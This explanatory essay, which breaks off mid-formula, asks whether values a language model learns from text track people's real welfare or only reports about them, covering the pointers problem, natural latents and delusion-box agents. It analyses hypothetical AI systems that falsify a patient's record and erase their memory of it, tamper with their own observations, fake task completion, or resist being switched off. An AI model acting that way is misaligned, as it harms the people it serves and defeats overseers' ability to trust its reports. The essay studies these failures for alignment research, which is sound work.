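# Does Care Learned from Text Attach to People or to Reports About Them?

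## The question: three things that learned care could be about

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting enormous amounts of existing text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and much of what they do looks like concern for their users. If someone describes crushing chest pain, for example, the assistant will normally urge them to call an ambulance. Here, "care" means a lasting disposition to act for someone's good, whether or not the system feels anything.

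Suppose a model has learned a caring disposition from text. Text about people is a report on them, so the care might be directed at the people and how they actually fare, or at the reports. Nobody would notice the difference while the reports were true. The difference matters once a system can write the reports itself, and it underlies part of the dispute over whether a very capable AI would spare human beings.

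### How people reach a language model

Training starts with prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage runs "After the operation the patient felt much better" and the model gave "better" a probability of 0.6, the error is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If it had given "better" a probability of 0.02, the error would be about 3.9. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary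 of Training Content* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, with no audio or video.

The resulting model continues text and does little else. To make it an assistant, developers add a stage of training that relies largely on rewarding the model's outputs. They usually begin by training the model to predict example conversations, using the same method as before. Then people compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, a separate network learns to score new answers by predicting those choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward instead. The big developers still work broadly like this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers, and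 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward.

A person enters this process only as tokens. "My mother is feeling better" is the same row of tokens whether the mother is better or has died. Models can also take in images, but software first turns them into numerical pieces that the model handles much as it handles tokens. When a model calls an outside tool, such as a weather service or a hospital database, the reply joins the text the model is working from, as Barolo explains.

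The reward is a number, not a token, but it comes from a judgment of the model's answer. A rater may prefer a soothing reply to a worrying one, and the reward does not reflect whether the user ever saw a doctor. Barolo notes that this kind of training encourages sycophancy, the habit of putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy. A developer could instead reward the model for how its users were doing a month later, but that reward would still be based on a survey or a record.

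### People are in a similar position

This does not show that a model can only care about tokens, because the same reasoning would imply that people can only care about patterns of light and sound.

*The Pointers Problem* describes the human side. Eyes and ears receive light and vibration, from which a mind has to infer that there are trees, cars and other people. Yet the essay's author wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy, including people the author will never meet. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a more everyday example. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote. Hearing nothing, he concluded that they were resting in the kitchen and were reasonably happy. He adds that he would act to avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

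Both writers are describing their own motives, and people can be wrong about those. Unlike a language model, a person can also walk into the kitchen and look, and has a body and a brain that evolution shaped before any learning began. So the human case shows that receiving everything as input is not, on its own, a reason to think language models can't care about people, but it doesn't show that they do.

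### Observations, states and what lies between

An observation is any input a system receives, such as tokens for a language model or sense data for a person. The world state is how things are, whether or not anyone observes it. A world model is a system's internal account of what produces its observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things survive by holding working models of the physical world in their minds. A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the system infers but never directly observes, such as whether a stranger is in pain.

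Do language models have world models at all? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. Let *w* be the world state, and let an observation function α turn it into the data that the network receives. The network's early computation, *f*₁, turns the data into internal activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g*, for instance a linear one, can read a simplified description φ(*w*) of the world off those activations, so that

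*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

They count the world model as learned only if no equally simple function could have read the same description straight off the raw data.

Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked sentiment, and Li and colleagues treat its activation as a model of the writer's state of mind. So prediction alone can produce an internal quantity that correlates with how somebody feels, although a network can track a quantity without valuing it. In their account, the neuron is checked against human labels, but the labellers see only the review. A neuron that tracked the writer's feelings and one that tracked how happy the review sounds would therefore pass the same test, except on reviews where the two differ, such as a glowing one that the seller paid for.

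Valuing needs one more term. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome or history a number, which an idealised agent tries to make as high as it can. In Hibbard's framework, for example, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history of actions and observations. A trained language model need not contain anything so tidy. The function is useful because it forces one to state what goes into it, and there are three candidates:

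- **Observation-based values** take observations as their input, so a false good report satisfies them as well as a true one.
- **Belief-based values** take as their input the agent's own future belief about the world.
- **State-based values** take states of the world as their input, which the agent reaches through its world model.

The literature doesn't use these labels consistently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "belief-based rewards" for a proposed remedy for faked inputs, not for the belief-based values defined here.

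### Ana and her record

The following case and its numbers are invented. An AI assistant looks after a patient, Ana, and follows her progress through her medical record. It has three options.

- **A.** Arrange treatment. Ana then recovers with probability 0.7, and the record is accurate.
- **B.** Write "recovered" in her record. Her real chance of recovering is 0.1.
- **C.** Do the same as in B and then erase its own memory of having done so. Her real chance is still 0.1, but the assistant would afterwards believe that she is well with probability 0.95.

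Let *S* be 1 if Ana recovers and 0 if she doesn't. Let *R* be 1 if the record reads "recovered" and 0 if it doesn't. Let *b* be the probability the assistant will later assign to Ana's having recovered. An assistant with state-based values scores an option by the expected value of *S*. With observation-based values, it uses the expected value of *R*, and with belief-based values, the expected value of *b*.

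| Option | State-based: Ana's health | Observation-based: her record | Belief-based: the assistant's later belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: treat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B: falsify the record | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C: falsify and forget | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |

An assistant with state-based values treats Ana. One with observation-based values falsifies the record and is indifferent to whether it remembers doing so. One with belief-based values falsifies the record and then forgets doing so.

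State-based values differ from belief-based values even though the assistant can't step outside its own world model to check on Ana. The assistant makes the same forecasts in every column of the table. When it chooses, it knows that C would probably leave Ana ill and its later self mistaken. The columns differ only in which of the forecast quantities counts. Under state-based values, the later self's confidence doesn't count, however high it is.

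In the middle row, belief-based values give B no credit, because the assistant would remember what it had done and would still give Ana a 0.1 chance. Under A, its later belief would be 1 after good news and 0 after bad, which averages 0.7. In general, if a reasoner keeps all its evidence and updates on it correctly, its expected later belief equals its present probability, so it can't plan to reassure itself. With these scores and an intact memory, an assistant with belief-based values would treat Ana exactly as well as one with state-based values. It might treat her worse only if it could tamper with its own memory or reasoning.

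C is less exotic for a language model than it sounds. A model works from the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, and a new session starts without the previous session's text unless something has saved it. An assistant that writes "recovered" and leaves no note that it made this up has more or less carried out C.

### What could tell them apart

Now suppose that Ana's record is always accurate and that the assistant can't alter it or its own memory. Then *R* equals *S* in every case, the later belief follows the record, and all three columns show the same number for every option. If the assistant must choose between this treatment and another with a 0.5 chance of success, it will choose the better one whichever kind of value it has. Because that choice is equally likely under each kind of value, the odds between them stay the same however many such choices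 we observe. This is why the ordinary good behaviour that language models often show is such weak evidence about which kind of value produced it.

A dissociation test is a choice between two options, one with the good report and the other with the good outcome. Separating all three kinds of value takes two such choices. Belief-based and state-based values both favour treatment when the choice is between A and B. The choice between A and C separates those two, but belief-based and observation-based values then both favour the fraud.

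Even then, the assistant might choose A for reasons other than care for Ana. It may follow a rule against false records, or it may expect an audit. Suppose auditors catch a false entry with probability *q* and replace it with the truth. Under observation-based values, B is then worth (1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, or 1 − 0.9*q*, which falls below 0.7 once *q* is greater than one third. An assistant that cares only about the record would therefore treat Ana properly in any hospital that catches more than a third of its false entries. An assistant that cares about Ana could also choose B, if its world model is bad enough that it thinks she has recovered.

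Formal arguments can establish whether state-based values make sense for a system that receives only observations, and when such a system has a reason to deceive itself. They also reveal the pointers problem, the difficulty of specifying what in the world a latent variable like "Ana's health" corresponds to. They can't predict which values a particular training process will produce, but they can show how much the training data leave undetermined.

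If some people will make a real sacrifice for an outcome they know they will never hear about, then a mind taught through the senses can have state-based values, or something close to them. That would not establish how often training on text would produce such values.

In controlled experiments, researchers can build both choices that Ana's case requires, vary the chance of an audit, and look for the relevant latent variables inside the network. But a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI calls this evaluation awareness and lists it among the limits of its own alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

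Models in use face real people and real graders, but many causes act on their behavior at once. OpenAI now measures what it calls metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Anthropic tests whether its models falsely claim to have completed tasks, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 does so less than its predecessors. Such a false claim looks a lot like option B, but the model could also be mistaken about what it has done, and we can't tell which from the claim alone.

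## The pointers problem: valuing things one can only infer

In Ana's case, *S* was 1 if she recovered, and an assistant with state-based values wanted *S* to be 1. But "recovered" is a latent variable in somebody's world model, not a physical quantity. A doctor infers it from scans, blood tests and whether Ana is eating. If an AI is to act on the doctor's concern for her, the doctor's variable has to correspond to something in the world or in the AI's own model, and it is surprisingly hard to say what. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), described this problem in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*.

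### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth replaces the real person with an idealised one who has a causal world model: a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. This person chooses the action *a* that makes expected utility as high as possible,

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)],

where *X* stands for the variables in the model and do(*a*) means that the person brings *a* about, as opposed to merely hearing that it happened.

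Most of those variables are latent. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. So utility depends mostly on the true values of latent variables, whatever the person estimates them to be. Wentworth's example is that he may want someone who went missing ten years ago to have had a happy life since, though he may never learn whether they did. Or suppose he pays to have his name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If someone leaves the name off, he will probably never find out, yet he cares whether it is there. The mathematics allows for this, because an agent that maximises *expected* utility never has to learn what the utility turned out to be.

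The person never computes some of the variables at all. In a technique called lazy evaluation, a short program can define an infinite list and compute only the entries that are requested. Wentworth thinks that human world models work in a similar way. If utility is a sum *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + … and a decision affects only *X*₃, the person needs to compare only *f*(*X*₃) across the options. They can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger.

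Other variables may correspond to nothing. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are wouldn't satisfy them. What should an AI do for this person if there are no ghosts?

This is why Wentworth calls talk of his values "actually being satisfied" a type error. In programming, a type error occurs when a function receives the wrong kind of input, such as a square root function being given a word. A person's utility function takes variables in that person's model as inputs, so it can't be applied to the physical world until someone specifies how the world maps onto those variables. Wentworth still thinks that more than beliefs matters, since an AI that tricks him into thinking things are great doesn't make them great. But the inputs to his values can't be complete physical descriptions of the world either, because people had values long before anyone knew about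 quantum fields.

So he ends by asking which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in this agent's model, if any do. He also asks for a definition of "correspond" precise enough that an AI could have it as an objective. He expects that some latent variables will correspond to something and others won't. For example, an alien with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree yields information about other trees. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably have no such pattern behind them.

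An agent can still have state-based values. To choose between treating Ana and falsifying her record, her assistant needed only its own world model and forecasts. The problem arises when values have to be transferred from a person to an AI, or from an old world model to a better one.

### What an AI might learn instead

An AI might try to find out what someone values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. A few pictures show mass graves, mostly in news photographs, and the person ranks those worlds low. In other worlds the killings happen but no picture shows them, so the person ranks those worlds as if nothing were wrong. The AI concludes that people want to avoid mass graves in the news. If the number of graves in the pictures depends on how much the press reports, halving the coverage improves a world's ranking as much as halving the killings, and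 is probably easier. The AI has learned to serve the person's estimate of how the world is going, much as a fraudulent assistant serves the entry in Ana's record.

We could ask people to rank actions instead of pictures. Anyone who reads "suppress reports of the killings" will rank it low. Wentworth grants that this might work for a perfect reasoner with an accurate world model and unlimited computing power, but real people can't trace all the effects of what an AI might do, and their models are often wrong. Some actions may not fit into their models at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. We usually judge a model's accuracy by how well it predicts what we will observe, but here the model has to be right about latent variables, and it isn't clear what being right about "ghost" would involve.

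Could the AI watch what people do and work backwards to what they value? Nobody's choices reveal how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect. In the discussion under the essay, Wentworth made a more general point. Take any utility function on latent variables and average the latent variables out:

*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(*X*) | *o*, *a*].

The new function takes only observations *o* and actions *a*, and an agent that maximises it behaves exactly like one that maximises *u*.

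For Ana's assistant, *u*′ would give a record that reads "recovered" a value of 1 if the assistant had treated her, but only 0.1 if it had made the entry up. Treating her is then worth 0.7 and falsifying her record 0.1, as in the state-based column. So a dissociation test can rule out an assistant that values the entry alone, but not one that values entries according to how they came about. Perhaps this shouldn't worry us much, since Ana gets the same treatment whether the assistant values her health or *u*′. The difference would show if the assistant replaced its world model with one it hadn't allowed for when it worked out *u*′. It would then have to work out what health amounts to in the new model if it valued Ana's health, but could keep the old table of numbers if it valued *u*′.

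In the last of Wentworth's cases, an AI that uses the human's world model will make the human's mistakes, but if it uses its own, better model, the variables that the human's values depend on may not exist in that model.

### Demski's variations

Wentworth took the name of the problem from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In 2021 Demski replied with a follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, which separates several difficulties that people had been discussing as one. His background concern is Goodhart's law, which he takes to mean that an approximate version of someone's values is almost never good enough once a system optimises it hard.

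One difficulty Demski raises, which he calls the amplified values problem, is that people can't evaluate whole worlds, so it is unclear what it would mean to evaluate them *better* by the same values. Another, the compressed pointer problem, is how to give an AI the goal of serving human goals without first writing those goals down. A third is identifiability, for which he cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that too many utility functions always fit the data on human behavior, even if we keep only the simple ones. The simple functions that fit include some with exactly the wrong sign.

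The part closest to Wentworth's essay is what Demski calls ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. Suppose some people want to eliminate depression but can picture it only as a single underlying condition. An AI that wants to help them has a more detailed model, in which various symptoms and causes reinforce one another with no single variable behind them. Demski says that many psychologists do think of depression this way. The AI could probably treat these people better than they could treat themselves, but its model has no "depression" variable to reduce. It could use their cruder model and do a poor job, or it could adopt the goal of convincing them that depression is gone, which corresponds to option B in the example of Ana's hospital.

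Demski's proposed solution starts with the people who need help. They may come to trust the AI's judgment of depression above their own, as most of us would trust a psychiatrist with a distinguished research career. An AI should then pursue their values using whatever models *they* believe track the things they care about. Its estimate should track the truth, as people conceive of it. If the target were agreement with people's own estimates, the AI could achieve it by fooling them. I think this is the right target, although it depends heavily on people's ability to tell which experts deserve their trust, and a capable system could manipulate that judgment too.

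Demski treats that danger separately. An AI might tamper with the signal that measures its performance, which he regards as the easy wireheading problem. In the hard version, the AI changes people so that their values are easier to satisfy. One remedy is for the AI to always serve people's current values. It then gains nothing by changing what they will want, but its goal drifts as they change their minds. If the AI instead keeps the values people held when they switched it on, its goal is more stable, but it may resist those same people if they later reconsider.

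### Knowing what welfare is, and caring about it

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it treated two problems as one. A child who believes in ghosts has a concept that refers to nothing. An alien, by contrast, could talk with you about human happiness until you both agreed on what the word refers to, and still not care whether any human is happy. The commenter expected that a very capable AI would learn what people mean by their words, so an English sentence would be enough to pick out the right variable in its model. The remaining "motivation problem" would be to make the system care about that variable.

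Wentworth replied that even if the right variable exists somewhere inside the AI, the designers still need a way to point to it when they build the training signal. They might reward an AI whenever a person presses a button, and the person might promise to press it in return for a fusion power plant design. The AI could understand exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design with side effects that nobody will notice until after the button press. He accepted that the pointers problem is to specify what we mean well enough, and that getting an AI to follow the specification is a separate problem.

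Of the two, mostly the second applies to a language model that already has a good concept of human welfare. Such a model understands that a patient whose record is false may still be ill, since it has read many stories with plots that depend on that kind of error. But knowing this doesn't commit the model to doing anything about it, any more than it commits the alien.

But part of the first problem remains. Another participant in the discussion distinguished two possible meanings of "the AI understands what I mean". The AI's concept and mine might pick out the same things in the world, or the AI might be very good at predicting what I will do and say when I use the word. Predicting text trains the second ability directly. A model that predicts text well will probably need separate variables for how Ana is doing and what people would write about how she is doing, because the two differ whenever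 someone in a text is lying, mistaken or being brave. The designers therefore have to worry about which of these two concepts their training signal has picked out, rather than whether the model has a concept of welfare at all, since the signal comes from people's judgments of text. Whether training can target one concept without the other depends on the data, as discussed later.

### When the world model changes

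Peter de Blanc described a single-agent version of the problem nine years before Wentworth, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He writes that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer determine which states meet its goal. People may be more exposed to this problem than they realise, since *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that everything humans value exists only in high-level models.

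An agent can avoid the crisis by valuing only its own inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that values a signal may manipulate the signal. He prefers to translate the agent's utility function from the old model to the new one. If *U* assigns utilities to the states of the old model and φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states, then the agent can score a new state by taking the expected value of *U* over that distribution.

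To find φ, he looks for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict roughly the same sensor readings. A search program adjusts the translations to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

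De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It thinks the corridor has four cells, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five cells. The second column below shows the best translation from ten runs of the search. The last column varies his example by applying the same translation to an agent that had wanted to stand in the second of the old cells.

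| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would give. But the agent could always see the right end, so a value placed on what it saw would have translated equally well. The second cell is a better test because the agent's sensor can't distinguish it from the third. The translation still gives a sensible answer there, valuing the middle cell at 0.5, but only because it uses how the cells connect as well as how they look. Nobody can say whether 0.5 is correct for a cell that the agent's old model didn't contain.

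De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it becomes impractical when there are many states. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed *The Pointers Problem* and noted how close it was to de Blanc's paper, proposed building the translation in from the start. Her agent begins with a deliberately loose model in which its values are defined. It then considers only more detailed theories that come with a map back to the loose model, so it can apply its values to every theory it considers. The drawback is that the loose model can never change, so someone has to get it right at the outset.

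### Natural latents

De Blanc's agent looks for a translation after its model has changed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when an agent can be sure in advance that a translation will exist. They had some reason for optimism. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that they have mostly worked out what there is to name before they hear the name. Researchers also find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to arrive at similar ones.

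Their set-up has two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and may explain them with completely different latent variables. They require each agent's latent variable Λ to account for everything that the two observables have in common. This is the *mediation* condition: once you know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂, or

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).

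The *redundancy* condition is that you can work out Λ from either observable alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. In practice this holds only approximately, and the condition becomes that very little uncertainty about Λ remains once you know either observable. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

The earlier essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives a small example. Alice draws random purple and green lines. She copies only the green ones and sends them to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two finished pictures because you can read them off either picture, and once you know them, Alice's purple lines don't help you predict Bob's.

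Now suppose that Carol remembers only the green lines and Dan remembers the whole of Alice's picture. Dan's memory also mediates between the pictures, though it includes a lot of unnecessary detail. Carol's variable is a function of Dan's, since he can ignore the purple, but Dan's isn't a function of hers.

The theorem generalises this. Whatever two observables share has to pass through any variable that mediates between them. If you can read Λ off each observable alone, then Λ is part of what they share, so every mediating variable determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other variable has this guarantee. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially mediates. So if Alice wants her variable to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Two natural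 latents over the same observables always determine each other.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

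Temperature is their standard example of a natural latent. Any reasonably large chunk of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature of the whole, and given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are independent. This solves the problem for de Blanc's agent. If the new physics makes the same predictions about two chunks of the gas and explains what they have in common, then its variables determine the temperature, whether or not it includes atoms.

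The theorem guarantees fairly little, though. Bob has Alice's concept only in the sense that someone could compute it from what he has, perhaps by a very complicated function. The previous section's definition of a world model required the function that reads the world off a network's activations to be simple, but the theorem has no such requirement. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have the hard task of working out which words go with which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't cover motivation, so Carol and Dan can agree completely about the green lines even if only one of them likes green.

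### How far the work had got by 2026

In his end-of-year report, *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth described natural latents as a foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and said that he and Lorell were looking for the next. His long-term aim is to understand an AI's internal concepts well enough to find a suitable one and point the AI's search for plans at it. If this worked, it would deal with both reference and motivation. But researchers can learn from natural latents which information passes between parts of a system, and much less about how a mind would represent it. Wentworth called the study of how trained networks represent the structure of their environment "wide open". Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

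The main advance from elsewhere is a theory by Sam Eisenstat, which Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions by fetching every notebook tagged for one of the questions, and they aim to keep the pile of notebooks small. It helps to put material that several answers share into a separate notebook, and these shared notebooks serve as concepts. Eisenstat proved that any two people who organise the notebooks nearly as well as possible will have roughly matching ones. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement result for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Perfect agreement still requires a strong condition, that a single observation is enough to determine every concept that bears on it.

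Both theories have done best on simple physical systems. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly returning to gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees, and very rarely discussing anything like friendship or goodness, even though much of the debate is about human values. It proposes monogamy and consciousness as test cases, but neither has been worked through yet. A reader of *The Plan* made the harsher criticism that Wentworth and Lorell had looked at a few examples and jumped straight to a general theory.

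### Is a person's welfare a natural latent?

The answer depends on which observables one starts from. Suppose Ana is well with probability 0.5 (the numbers in this example are invented). If she is well, she says so in her messages. If she is ill, there is an even chance that she is stoical and tells everyone she is fine every month. Take her January and February messages as the two observables, and suppose the rest of their content is unrelated. Whether she *says* she is fine is then a natural latent, because either month's messages reveal it and, once you know it, the two months' messages have nothing else in common.

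Her health fails both conditions. Someone who reads that she is fine should believe it with probability 2/3, and on average about 0.69 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty remain. Her health also doesn't fully account for what the months have in common, because an ill patient who says she is fine in January is more likely to say so again in February. So for these messages, the theorem guarantees that any two agents who explain them will share the concept of Ana's report, but not that they will share a concept of her health.

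The result reverses with different observables. If a blood test and a physical examination each reveal her true state 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, either one leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about her health. Her health is then close to a natural latent, and any variable that explains what the two results have in common determines her health to within about 0.16 bits. This holds even if the results reach the agent as text, provided that someone copied them down accurately.

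*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) points out that latent variables belong to an environment, and that language models have mostly observed human writing rather than the physical world. That writing can still provide evidence about people's actual conditions, because it includes laboratory reports, relatives' letters, and accounts by people who said they were fine and later explained that they weren't. When several sources with independent errors describe the same person, her actual condition best explains what they have in common. If they all derive from her own account or a single record, however, that report explains the agreement just as well.

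Physical health is also the easy part of welfare. Mood changes from hour to hour, so a single observation can't show how someone's life is generally going, but two long periods of observation might each show it. Wentworth and Lorell similarly get better bounds for the bias of a die by treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500. Consciousness is harder. A comment on *The Plan* argues that concepts such as love, humor and probably consciousness come naturally to people because people have similar minds, and may come much less naturally to an AI. A model that learns from human writing should be more likely to acquire these concepts than one that learns from physics, because it needs them to predict what people write. But nobody has shown that concepts useful for this prediction also meet the two conditions.

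The concept of welfare may also include a value judgment. In the discussion of *A Test Suite for Concepts*, one reader grouped "flourishing" with "pest" and "contamination", as words whose definitions include a judgment about whether the thing is good or bad. If so, two agents could agree on everything that has happened to Ana and everything she feels, and still disagree about whether her life is going well.

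## Delusion boxes and model-based utility functions: what the formal results show

The pointers problem arises when values have to pass from one world model to another. An agent with a good world model faces a different problem, because it may learn to produce the observations it wants to receive. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers four kinds of idealised agent and argues that three of them would do this whenever they could.

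### The delusion box

Their agents are variants of AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and treats simpler ones as exponentially more likely. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer could run AIXI (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026), but theorists use it because its failures come from its goal rather than from incompetence.

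Ring and Orseau put a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. When the world sends an observation *e*, the box applies a function *d* from observations to observations, and the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*e*).

The agent writes *d* itself. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action that affects the world. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent doesn't know the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be as confident about the box as their arguments require.

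The delusion box stands for any control an agent has over its own inputs. A robot, for example, might hold a picture in front of its camera. Ana's assistant would have this kind of control if it had permission to edit her record, and *d* would then change every entry to "recovered".

People often call this behavior wireheading, after experiments in which rats kept pressing a bar that stimulated the brain's pleasure center through an electrode, and neglected to eat. Usage varies, but *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word only for interference with how a reward is computed or observed, not for the many other ways of earning a reward without doing the task.

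### Four agents and what they do with it

The *reward-seeking* agent finds a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation and tries to collect as much as it can. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it uses the box, it gets a reward of 1 whenever the box is real, so using it is worth at least *P*. If it doesn't, it can expect *r* if the box is real and at most 1 if it isn't. It will therefore use the box once

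*P* > *P r* + (1 − *P*), or *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.7 the threshold is 1/1.3, so the agent uses the box once it is about 77 percent sure the box exists. With *r* = 0.2, 56 percent is enough. Further exploration can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1, so any reward-seeker that expects less than perfect rewards from working without the box will eventually use it.

The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes that, in a world without a box, honest work would earn the maximum utility and a failed attempt at faking would earn none. In Ana's case, treating her is worth only 0.7 to an assistant that values her record, and a failed forgery still leaves her a 0.1 chance of recovering. The assistant therefore forges the entry if *P* + 0.1(1 − *P*) is greater than 0.7, which happens when *P* exceeds two thirds. This is equivalent to the earlier result about audits, since a forgery that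 survives with probability two thirds is one that auditors catch a third of the time.

A *goal-seeking* agent gets its utility once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the condition has length *L*, and reaching the goal without the box takes *n* steps. The agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that this will work, *P*, is greater than 2^(*L* − *n*). For example, suppose Ana would need eight days to recover, each day is one step, and the assistant's goal is a single entry reading "recovered". Then *L* is 1, *n* is 8, and the assistant will try to fake the entry if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that this will work.

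The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes many wrong guesses while learning how a complicated world works, but fewer while learning that the box exists. It can then program the box to send monotonous observations, which it will always predict correctly.

Of these three agents, only the reward-seeker can keep observing the world while it cheats, because it can alter the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. The other two have to replace what they observe, which Ring and Orseau think makes them more like human drug users.

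The *knowledge-seeking* agent does best when its history is one it would have considered very improbable, because such a history rules out as many environments as possible. The box is useless to this agent because the agent wrote the box's program and can learn nothing from its output about the world behind it. To learn more, the agent has to let the real observations through.

Ring and Orseau recommend this fourth design, the knowledge-seeker, for artificial general intelligence, but their case for it is fairly thin. They present "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker covers only an optimal version that already knows the true environment, and they claim that this version won't use the box *consistently*. They merely expect the learning version to behave the same way.

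Another weakness of this kind of agent is that noise distracts it in a random world, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains. In the software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017), such an agent stopped exploring its grid to watch a nearby tile that produced random observations. A variant that values changes in its own beliefs ignored the tile and explored normally, since watching noise doesn't change its beliefs about anything else.

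Even a knowledge-seeker that works perfectly cares about nobody. It would find Ana's unexpected death more rewarding than the recovery it had predicted.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the environment can replace a reward-seeker with a program that always receives a reward of zero. With the box, the original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. A goal-seeker might first look for somewhere safe to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. An agent with a box therefore won't necessarily be passive, because anyone who might switch it off still matters to it.

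### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard proposed to keep the agent but change how it calculates utility. It does so in two steps.

First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history *h* of actions and observations. It picks the program *q* for which

P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|)

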